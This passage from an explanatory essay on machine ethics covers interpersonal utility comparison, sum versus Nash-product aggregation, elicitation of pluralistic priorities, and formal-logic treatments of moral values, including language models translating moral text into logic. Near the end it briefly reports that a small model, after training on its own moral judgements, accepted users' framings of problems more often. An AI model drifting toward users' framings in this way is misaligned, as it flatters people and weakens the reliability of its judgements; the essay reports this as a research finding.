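A designer could instead ask for some utilities along with the rankings. In the care home, asking each of the four residents how much plan b is worth if plan a is worth 10 would distinguish the first table from the second. Shah reports that a few such questions can sharply reduce distortion. But *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that, to keep distortion below a fixed bound however many options there are, a rule that doesn't use chance must ask each person a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options.

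Research on how many bits each voter must send shows that a short, well-designed message can produce less distortion than a much longer ranked ballot, so the form of the question matters too. But all of these methods add up the answers, which makes sense only if a 9 from one resident means the same as a 9 from another.

### What the numbers have to mean

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen classified rules by the information they use. If a change to the numbers that record preferences can never alter a rule's result, the rule does not use the information that the change destroys.

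The table shows the results of this test for the utilitarian sum and two rival rules, maximin and the Nash product. Maximin depends only on the utility of whoever is worst off. The Nash product multiplies the individual utilities and picks the option with the largest product.

| Change to the utilities | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everyone's by the same positive number | Same result | Same result | Same result |
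| Multiply each person's by a positive number of her own | Can change | Can change | Same result |
| Add to each person's a number of her own | Same result | Can change | Can change |
| Apply the same increasing function to everyone's | Can change | Same result | Can change |

Adding utilities requires comparable units, so that a gain of 1 means the same for everyone, but not a common zero. If we add 10 to every utility in the first table except those of the three residents who rank c first, each plan's total rises by 60 and plan a stays ahead. Maximin compares levels of utility, so its choice does change. It picks b before the change, because b leaves nobody below 1, and c afterwards, because c then leaves nobody below 6.

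The Nash product does not require comparable units, but it does require a meaningful zero. It picks b in all three tables because a and c each give somebody a utility of zero. If we add 1 to every utility in the third table, the products become 81 for a, 6,272 for b and 47,916 for c, and the choice changes to c.

Sen's approach also explains how utilities can escape Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that use only rankings. However, Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns if each person's utilities are on a private scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, even though they record how strongly she prefers one option to another. Independence now requires that the group's ranking of a and b depend only on each person's utilities for a and b, and on a private scale those two numbers show only which option she prefers. For example, adding 80 to utilities of 10 and 1 and then dividing by 9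 turns them into 10 and 9. The rule must therefore rank a and b the same way in the first table as in the second, and in general it can use only the rankings.

If units are comparable, we may no longer rescale one person's utilities without rescaling everyone else's, so the argument fails. The utilitarian sum then meets all of Arrow's conditions if the group's ranking may contain ties. It works for every table of utilities, produces no cycles, respects unanimity, compares two options using only the utilities of those two, and has no dictator.

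### Can we compare utilities between people?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of different people's satisfaction have no scientific basis. We can observe which of two things a person chooses, but no observation shows that her satisfaction is greater than someone else's. In 1938 he recalled a story in which a Brahmin told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with this view, but he thought that no scientific demonstration could prove the Brahmin wrong, and that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption.

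Harsanyi replied that we compare people's satisfactions all the time by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes rather than our own. A nurse deciding which of two tired patients gets the only free bed makes this kind of comparison. Harsanyi thought people's minds are similar enough to give such judgements some factual basis, even though the judgements are often uncertain.

Sen replied that rough comparisons are often enough. His example was Nero, who is supposed to have played music while Rome burned. We can conclude that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and everyone else's suffering, as long as we reject the extreme rates at which his pleasure would outweigh their suffering.

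We can do the same for the care home. Let one unit of utility for the four residents who favour plan a be worth k units for the other five. In the first table, the totals are then 40k for a, 4k + 27 for b and 28 for c. Plan a has the greatest total if k is above 0.75, plan b if k is between 0.25 and 0.75, and plan c if k is below 0.25. If we are confident only that k lies between 0.8 and 1.25, we can choose a. If k could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2, we can rule out c but cannot choose between a and b.

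Others accept Robbins's conclusion and treat the common scale as a decision about fairness. The unit-sum assumption gives everyone the same total to distribute, while the unit-range assumption sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Both seem fair, but they can lead to different choices. In the first table, a wins under unit-sum, as before, but b wins under unit-range, where the totals are 4 for a, 4.9 for b and about 4.7 for c. Both assumptions also give a resident with a mild preference the same influence as one who would be in pain.

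This decision also arises in recent work on AI alignment. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to train a model to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, citing Harsanyi's theorem to justify the sum. The designers must still choose the weights. As in the Moral Machine system, people who answer more consistently get larger utilities.

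Robbins was right that equal treatment is an ethical assumption, but ranked-choice rules rest on assumptions of the same kind. The Borda count gives one step on a ballot the same weight for every resident, whether the step separates comfort from pain or one flavour of soup from another.

### Which compromise do people prefer?

Even with perfectly comparable numbers, a designer has to decide whether to add them up. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the Nash product better. They asked US participants to advise a local health department by picking "the best compromise" from three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by making medical visits cheaper, shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life.

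In one scenario, the proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so a gain counts for more when it goes to a group that has little.

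Moore and colleagues collected 216 responses to such conflicts in each of four conditions. Participants who saw only text chose the proposal with the highest product 116 times and the one with the highest sum 37 times. Participants who saw charts chose the highest product 145 to 165 times and the highest sum 24 to 38 times, depending on the condition. One chart showed the sums as areas, which should have favored the utilitarian answer, but people still preferred the proposal with the highest product. They also preferred it to the proposals selected by maximin and by a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty was.

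The responses with charts are the better evidence. In scenarios where the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 text-only responses picked it, and guessing would have produced about 44. With charts, 85 to 100 did. The wording may also have influenced the result, because "compromise" suggests that every group should get something. People might answer differently if they were asked for the policy that does the most good.

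The product's ranking also depends on where zero is set. The experiment measured utility by what each group gained, with a minimum of 1. If every group already had 100 units of benefit before the department acted, the products for the second and third proposals would be 101 × 201 × 201 = 4,080,501 and 151³ = 3,442,951, so the product would rank the second above the third, as the sum does. A machine that used the Nash product would therefore need data on what people would have without its help.

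Moore and colleagues also looked for conflicts between the two rules in existing datasets. They found 89 in 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine, and 1,521 in 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. Conflicts seem rare, but a machine that makes millions of decisions would still encounter many.

### When one person has several priorities

All of these methods assume that a person's answers reveal what she wants. Flanigan and Si (2026) show in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this assumption can fail even for one honest person who answers unlimited questions. They consider someone who judges a machine's whole decision rule by several priorities, such as helping as many people as possible, protecting her family and treating groups equally, but the machine learns from her choices between two options in single cases.

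Suppose a care robot has a free hour on each of two evenings and can spend each hour with Rosa or Tom. A nurse mainly wants neither to be left out, so she gives this priority a weight of 0.9. A rule for allocating the hours scores 1 on this priority if Rosa and Tom get one evening each, and 0 if one of them gets both. Because Rosa is her aunt, the nurse also gives a weight of 0.1 to a second priority, on which a rule's score is the share of evenings that Rosa gets.

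Someone asks the nurse whom the robot should visit on the first evening. Her main priority favours Rosa if Tom gets the second evening, and Tom if Rosa does. She does not know who will get the second evening, and the two possibilities cancel out exactly, so she follows the family priority and says Rosa. She says Rosa for the second evening for the same reason. A program that learns from these answers will send the robot to Rosa both times, which scores 0.1 by the nurse's own standards. One evening each would score 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

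Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way on every question, no method of analysing the answers can recover its weight, which could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Priorities that cancel out only partly can lead the program to a wrong result. If the nurse wanted Rosa to have slightly more than half of the robot's time, her answers would favour Rosa in every case, and the program could conclude that Rosa should get all of it.

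The proof assumes that the person gives equal consideration to everything the rule might do elsewhere. If the question had mentioned that Tom would get the second evening, the nurse could have answered it properly. The result therefore applies to questions about isolated cases, like those the Moral Machine asked. A voter who wanted driverless cars to avoid putting most of the risk on old people could not have expressed this by choosing between two accidents. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

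Forcing people to choose also hides indecision. A person may be indifferent because nothing she cares about is at stake, or torn because two strong priorities conflict. In a ranking without ties, both appear as ordinary preferences. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who had compared kidney patients and found that 18 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

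They then simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whoever resembled them. The rules the program learned from these answers lost 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case. Allowing an "undecided" answer made learning much faster. In one typical setting, about 25 questions were enough to estimate the weights closely, while forced choices left an error more than three times as large even after 100 questions. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might answer "undecided" just to avoid a hard question.

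## What do logical formulas leave out of moral values, and can it be restored?

Better questions can recover some of the information that a ranking omits. But a logical theory also has to describe the options with predicates such as Harmful(x), which loses other kinds of information before anybody votes. This loss matters most when a machine applies a principle such as "never harm a resident" on its own.

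### Degree and context

In the bedside theory, an action is either harmful or not. Waking a man at midnight and giving him a fatal overdose both count as harmful, so the no-harm axiom forbids both. If these were the robot's only options, the no-dead-end axiom would make the theory inconsistent, even though the robot should clearly wake him.

A designer can restore degree by replacing the predicate with a number, as HERA and other utilitarian programs do. But how much harm an action does also depends on the circumstances. In *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025) propose weights that change with the context. Their example is a driverless car that puts avoiding casualties first, avoiding damage second and staying on course third. On empty roads, it takes route B, which causes less damage. If two pedestrians are on route B, it takes route A. If three people are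 on route A, its current course, and two are on route B, it must decide whether to steer into the two to spare the three. Upreti et al. then ask whether it should matter that some of these people are children, or that one is an exceptionally skilled doctor.

To combine the possibilities, they score an action a by its expected utility:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) × P(eⱼ | cᵢ) × u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ).

Here cᵢ is a circumstance, eⱼ is an ethical principle, and P(eⱼ | cᵢ) is the principle's priority in that circumstance. Suppose a dose is urgent with probability p and otherwise routine. Health has priority 0.9 and rest 0.1 for an urgent dose, and 0.3 and 0.7 for a routine one. Waking the patient scores 1 for health and −1 for rest, and waiting scores 0 for both. The total for waking is 0.8p − 0.4(1 − p), so the robot wakes the patient if p is above one third.

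The formula requires the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, as if only one circumstance could hold at a time. But a patient can both be in critical condition and have a history of heart disease, which are two of the paper's examples. A designer would therefore need an entry for every combination of circumstances, and twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

Default rules handle context through exceptions, but nobody can list every exception in advance. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, points out that laws therefore often use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave the courts to apply them case by case. A robot at a bedside can't ask a court how to apply such terms.

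Some of the context may also lie in the past. Bench-Capon uses Aesop's fable of the ant, who worked all summer, and the grasshopper, who played and has to beg for food in winter. If basic needs come before luxuries, the ant should give up its feast to keep the grasshopper alive. But the grasshopper is hungry by its own choice, and Bench-Capon observes that feeding it would condone that choice. A theory that recorded only who was hungry would treat it the same as an ant whose store had burned down. A default rule can make the distinction:

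share(X) ← hungry(X), not idle(X).

However, this rule also feeds any idler whose idleness nobody recorded.

### Conflict without contradiction

The man's refusal to be woken made the bedside theory entail both Permitted(wake) and "not Permitted(wake)", and therefore every other sentence. For example, Permitted(wake) entails "Permitted(wake) or Permitted(overdose)", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is. But "not Permitted(wake)" rules out the first part, so Permitted(overdose) follows without any facts about overdoses.

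A nurse with the same two duties would choose one rather than conclude that she may do anything, and she might apologise in the morning for neglecting the other. A logic for ethics should therefore be able to represent both duties and still give a usable answer.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes such conflicts formally. Let P describe the situation, let D₁ state that the agent fulfils the first duty, and let D₂ state that the agent fulfils the second. P is consistent with D₁ and with D₂, but not with both together, because the nurse can fulfil either duty but not both. A contradiction arises only if the theory asserts that she fulfils both.

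In a *defeasible* logic, a rule's conclusion stands only if no stronger rule defeats it. Suppose a robot's rule "do not wake a patient who has refused" is weaker than its rule "wake a patient for an urgent dose". If the dose is urgent, the second rule defeats the first and the robot wakes him; otherwise it lets him sleep. Dyoub and colleagues describe how Marek Sergot used defeasible imperatives, written in answer set programming, for a dilemma about a group of diabetics. He thought an earlier treatment based on competing arguments did not scale.

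Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, rank a machine's possible actions by the principles they violate. The title refers to raising a model as one raises a child, because they want these checks to guide a model's training from the start instead of only filtering its output afterwards. Each principle has a priority, and a designer can also mark it as a hard rule. The program compares two actions as follows:

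1. If only one of them violates a hard rule, it prefers the other.
2. Otherwise, it counts the principles that each action violates at the highest priority level and prefers the action with fewer.
3. If the counts are equal, it moves down to the next level.
4. If they are equal at every level, it reports that the ethical model cannot decide.

In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, and protecting life has priority 100. Lying violates truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore prefers the lie, although it has no rule that permits lying to save a life. It can still list the lie as a violation, much as the nurse still owes an apology. The program also discloses confidential information in an emergency, because avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has 40. When it cannot decide, it can ask a human, and the designers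 can use the case to find a missing principle or write a new training example.

Drechsler and Plump wrote the core of the program in C and illustrated it with five invented scenarios. They did not train a model with it or compare its choices with people's.

Drechsler and Plump's printed program has two weaknesses that their scenarios do not expose. First, it records only whether an action endangers human life, not how many lives. Suppose one option endangers a thousand people, while another endangers one person and also requires a lie. If the options are otherwise equal, the program chooses the truthful one and endangers the thousand. Second, it treats non-discrimination as a hard rule but not the protection of life, so it would endanger a life rather than discriminate. In the paper's example, the alternative to discrimination is a minor inconvenience, which makes the hard rule much easier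 to accept. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a strict priority order may be too rigid, and mention thresholds and partial orders as possible refinements.

### Values without a common ranking

In a complete ranking, any two options are either equally good or one is better. Some choices don't seem to work like that. Suppose a resident can move abroad to live with her daughter or stay near her oldest friends, and finds neither option better. If the options were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly larger room, would make it the better choice, but she may well remain just as torn. Philosophers call the values behind such a choice incommensurable, and no complete ranking can represent her view, even with ties. In Drechsler and Plump's program, two actions that violate different principles of equal priority tie at that level, but even the smallest difference at a lower level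 then decides between them.

*Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) uses a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked, to state which values take precedence over others. In its example, a doctor can save a patient, which is worth 10 for human life, or give chocolates to eleven patients, which is worth 11 for pleasure. A utilitarian sum favours the chocolates. The Pareto principle gives no preference, because each action is better on one value. If life takes precedence over pleasure, the doctor should save the patient however many chocolates she could hand out.

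Their general rule prefers action a to action b if

- a is better than b on at least one value, and
- for every value on which a is worse, a is better on some other value that takes precedence over it.

They prove that these preferences are transitive and that no two actions are each preferred to the other. If no value takes precedence over any other, the rule is the same as the Pareto principle.

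The rule can also represent an undecided case. If saving the patient meant revealing a secret about him, and the designer had not ranked life against privacy, neither action would be preferable. But a higher-ranked value always overrides a lower-ranked one. If life ranked above comfort, prolonging one life by a minute would justify leaving eleven people in pain all night.

Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines with power over people's lives should sometimes be undecided. He starts from Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, which concern populations of different sizes. The simplest has four conditions that many people find plausible. To see how they conflict, suppose that population A contains a million people, all with an excellent welfare level of 100, and that a level below 5 makes a life barely worth living.

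1. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a very large number of people at level 1. The result is no worse than A, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Replace this with an equal population of the same size at level 2. If there are enough newcomers, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and nearly everyone gains.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
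4. A is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, including the one at level 3.

The first three steps make the population at level 3 better than A, which contradicts the fourth.

Eckersley's solution is to leave some of these comparisons undecided, and he proves that at least two of the four must be. If a machine accepts the first three, transitivity forces it to rank the last population above A, so it rejects the fourth instead of leaving it undecided.

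He also considers a machine that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. For a cycle of N comparisons, this minimum chance is 1/N.

According to Eckersley, an undecided machine could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or investigate further. He concedes that none of these is ideal. A machine that uses probabilities could also take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next most likely by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

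Indecision does not satisfy the four conditions, since each requires a verdict. Some philosophers prefer to give up a condition. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a machine on such a view while there is so little agreement about it. Eckersley's position is reasonable for a machine that can wait for a human, but less useful for one that has to act at once.

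Probabilities also suit some kinds of indecision better than others. They fit a person who thinks there is a right ranking but doesn't know what it is. The resident torn between her daughter and her friends may know everything relevant, and giving each option a 50 per cent chance of being better would misdescribe her indecision.

### The reasons behind a value

Suppose a designer adds the predicate Undignified(x) to the care robot's theory, with an axiom that forbids anything undignified. The theory lists two undignified acts: washing a resident with the door open, and talking about him as if he were not there. It doesn't imply anything about whether putting a camera in his bathroom is undignified. A nurse could work that out because she knows why washing him with the door open is undignified, whereas the theory only labels it so.

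In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize preference rankings and plain-text instructions on similar grounds. Suppose one group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits on harmful speech because dignity and safety come first. Each group could respond to the other's reasons. A system that stores only rankings omits those reasons and records only which group puts free speech above moderation and which does the reverse, as if they merely had different tastes. Plain-text instructions can be too vague. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" does not determine whether it should give them, refuse, or explain the concepts.

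The proposed "thick models of value" represent how a value relates to reasons, social practices and other values. One approach excludes goals that are only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Another checks whether a new value improves on the ones people held before. For example, respect for the person one is talking to may explain when honesty should come first and when tact should.

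Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues have tried this with a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about what they would attend to when choosing a response in hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to record criteria such as kindness or support instead of slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

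Edelman and colleagues are not arguing against formal methods. They compare a thick model to a grammar, and think that reliable moral reasoning requires more formal structure than plain text has. A logical theory can include some of this structure:

For all x, if Exposes(x) and not Agreed(x), then Undignified(x).

Given that a bathroom camera exposes the resident and he has not agreed to it, this axiom forbids the camera. But someone could ask why exposure matters, and the theory will eventually reach a predicate it does not explain. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

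### Principles and cases

Particularists think the problem lies with general principles themselves. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If Tom borrows a book from Rosa, this is usually a reason to return it to her, but arguably not if he discovers that she stole it from a library. Adding an exception for stolen books would not satisfy a particularist, because some further circumstance could always change how the theft affects what Tom should do.

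One reply is that a machine can learn its principles from cases, as the medical adviser MedEthEx does. Dyoub and colleagues explain that MedEthEx and EthEl, which reminds older people to take their medicine, learn a relation supersedes(A₁, A₂). It holds when action A₁ is preferable to A₂ in a dilemma. Each duty has a weight, and the right action has the greatest weighted sum of satisfied duties.

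For example, suppose an ethicist judges that a nurse should accept one patient's refusal of a drug but question another's. In both cases, questioning the refusal reduces the patient's autonomy by 1 unit. It prevents 1 unit of harm in the first case and 3 in the second. From these verdicts, a program could learn that the nurse should question a refusal if doing so prevents at least 3 units of harm for each unit of autonomy lost. If the ethicist later judged that the nurse should also question a refusal when this would prevent only 2 units of harm, the program would lower the threshold. Nobody has to write the principle or all its exceptions in advance.

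A particularist could answer that any finite list of consistent verdicts fits some rule, so finding such a rule does not show that morality follows it. The better test is whether the rule gives the right answer in cases the program was not given.

The program also relies on a fixed list of duties, and satisfying a duty always counts in an action's favour if its weight is positive. It can still handle the stolen book if the ethicist rates Tom's duty to Rosa as 0. But then the ethicist has recognised that the usual reason does not apply, while the program only adds up the ratings. Learning from cases therefore responds well to the worry about writing exceptions but is a weak answer to Dancy's objection.

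### Who decides that a predicate applies?

Even with a perfect set of principles, someone or something has to decide which predicates are true in each situation. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that can recommend a course of action either by using misleading emotional pressure or by stating the facts, making a recommendation and leaving the decision to the user. Their program ranks the second approach higher because the first violates both autonomy and non-manipulation. But the program cannot recognise manipulation itself. It relies on a true-or-false entry, so if another component wrongly classified the emotional pressure as honest advice, the program could approve it even though it applied its principles correctly.

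A derivation can therefore be valid and still reach a false conclusion, if its premises describe the situation wrongly.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, divide the work of translation into two tasks. The first is to choose a vocabulary and state what each symbol means. The second is to write the sentences in that vocabulary. They show that even a simple sentence about students passing exams has several acceptable translations, which differ in what else the theory can express. The same is true of "the resident consented":

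- Consented(r), for resident r
- Consented(r,p), for resident r and plan p
- Consented(r,p,t), for resident r, plan p and time t

The first version cannot distinguish consent to a blood test from consent to an operation. Only the third version can represent that the resident agreed on Monday and changed her mind on Tuesday.

According to Brunello and colleagues, no existing work on translation into first-order logic explicitly evaluates the choice of vocabulary. Researchers often test only whether a conclusion that follows in English also follows from the formulas, and wrong formulas can pass this test. Suppose the English premises are that the robot must not do anything a resident has refused, and that Rosa has refused a bath. If a program translates "refused" as Requested in both sentences, the formulas still correctly imply that the robot must not give Rosa a bath, but they also forbid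 it from doing anything a resident has requested.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now translate ordinary text into formulas, but there seem to be no published figures for how accurately they translate moral text. The nearest measurements come from mathematics and computer science. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) discusses a method in which one model turns formal statements back into ordinary language and another compares the result with the original text. This method rated 97 per cent of translations as correct, but a check by hand found only 67 per cent correct. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), models that worked in repeated steps wrote more formulas that the software accepted, but no more with the right meaning.

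Software can also check whether moral formulas have the right structure. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a language model extract dilemmas from four classic works of literature and write each one as a situation P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver confirmed that the formulas for 156 of the 185 dilemmas had the structure of a conflict. This doesn't show that the formulas match the books. The researchers had instructed the model to write duties that exclude each other, and it could often pass the test by writing D₂ as the negation of D₁, whatever the characters' duties were.

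Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used translation to look for contradictions in moral advice from language models. They wrote four scenarios:

- lying to a dying mother with dementia, who has forgotten that her husband is dead
- dividing a library budget between busy and small branches
- funding palliative care for ten children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year
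- dismissing an employee who is remorseful and in difficult circumstances.

For each scenario, they wrote three questions that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to virtues. They put all 36 questions to three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), which gave 108 answers. Gemini agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which adds operators for necessity, possibility and obligation. The researchers compared two answers only if they came from the same model and concerned the same scenario and kind of appeal, so each set of three answers gave three pairs. The table converts their published rates into numbers of conflicting pairs.

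| Scenario | Duties | Consequences | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying mother | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Library budget | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Hospital funding | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 9 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

The highest contradiction rate reported in the abstract, 78 per cent, is for the dying mother (7 of 9). Over all 108 pairs, the rate was about 18 per cent, or 19 conflicts. Llama had ten, GPT-OSS five and Mistral four. The paper gives overall averages of 22 per cent for consequences and 14 per cent for virtues, which are higher than the 19 and 8 per cent calculated from its own rows.

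The formulas in at least one of the conflicts are logically consistent. They come from two of Llama's answers about the dying mother. In simplified form, the first answer became M ↔ B and the second M ↔ O(W). M stands for the moral correctness of the choice, B for basing the decision on motives and consequences, and O(W) for an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and to consider long-term effects. Together, the two formulas entail B ↔ O(W). Nokhiz and colleagues object that B and O(W) do not mean the same thing. But statements with different meanings can both be true, and all eleven formulas printed for the two answers can be true together in a logical model with a single possible world.

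The translation also seems to use the symbol M for two different questions. In the first prompt, the question is whether it is right to lie to the mother, and in the second, it is whether it is right to tell her the truth. Someone could consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. Defining each symbol precisely, as Brunello and colleagues recommend, would have made the difference easier to notice.

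Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may lose ambiguity and hedging. Their study gives some evidence that a model's moral reasoning shifts with the wording of a question, but the conflict rates are not reliable counts of logical contradictions.

Consistent answers would not necessarily be good ones either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model by having it judge its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and by its own scoring it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. A model could likewise make the same mistake every time it translates a sentence.

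Drechsler and Plump suggest a more cautious use of language models. A model would propose formal properties based on a policy document, software would check that they were consistent and not redundant, and human experts would approve the final list. This is sensible for principles, which experts can review before the robot starts work. It does not help the robot decide whether Refused(wake) is true when a sleepy resident mumbles something at two in the morning.
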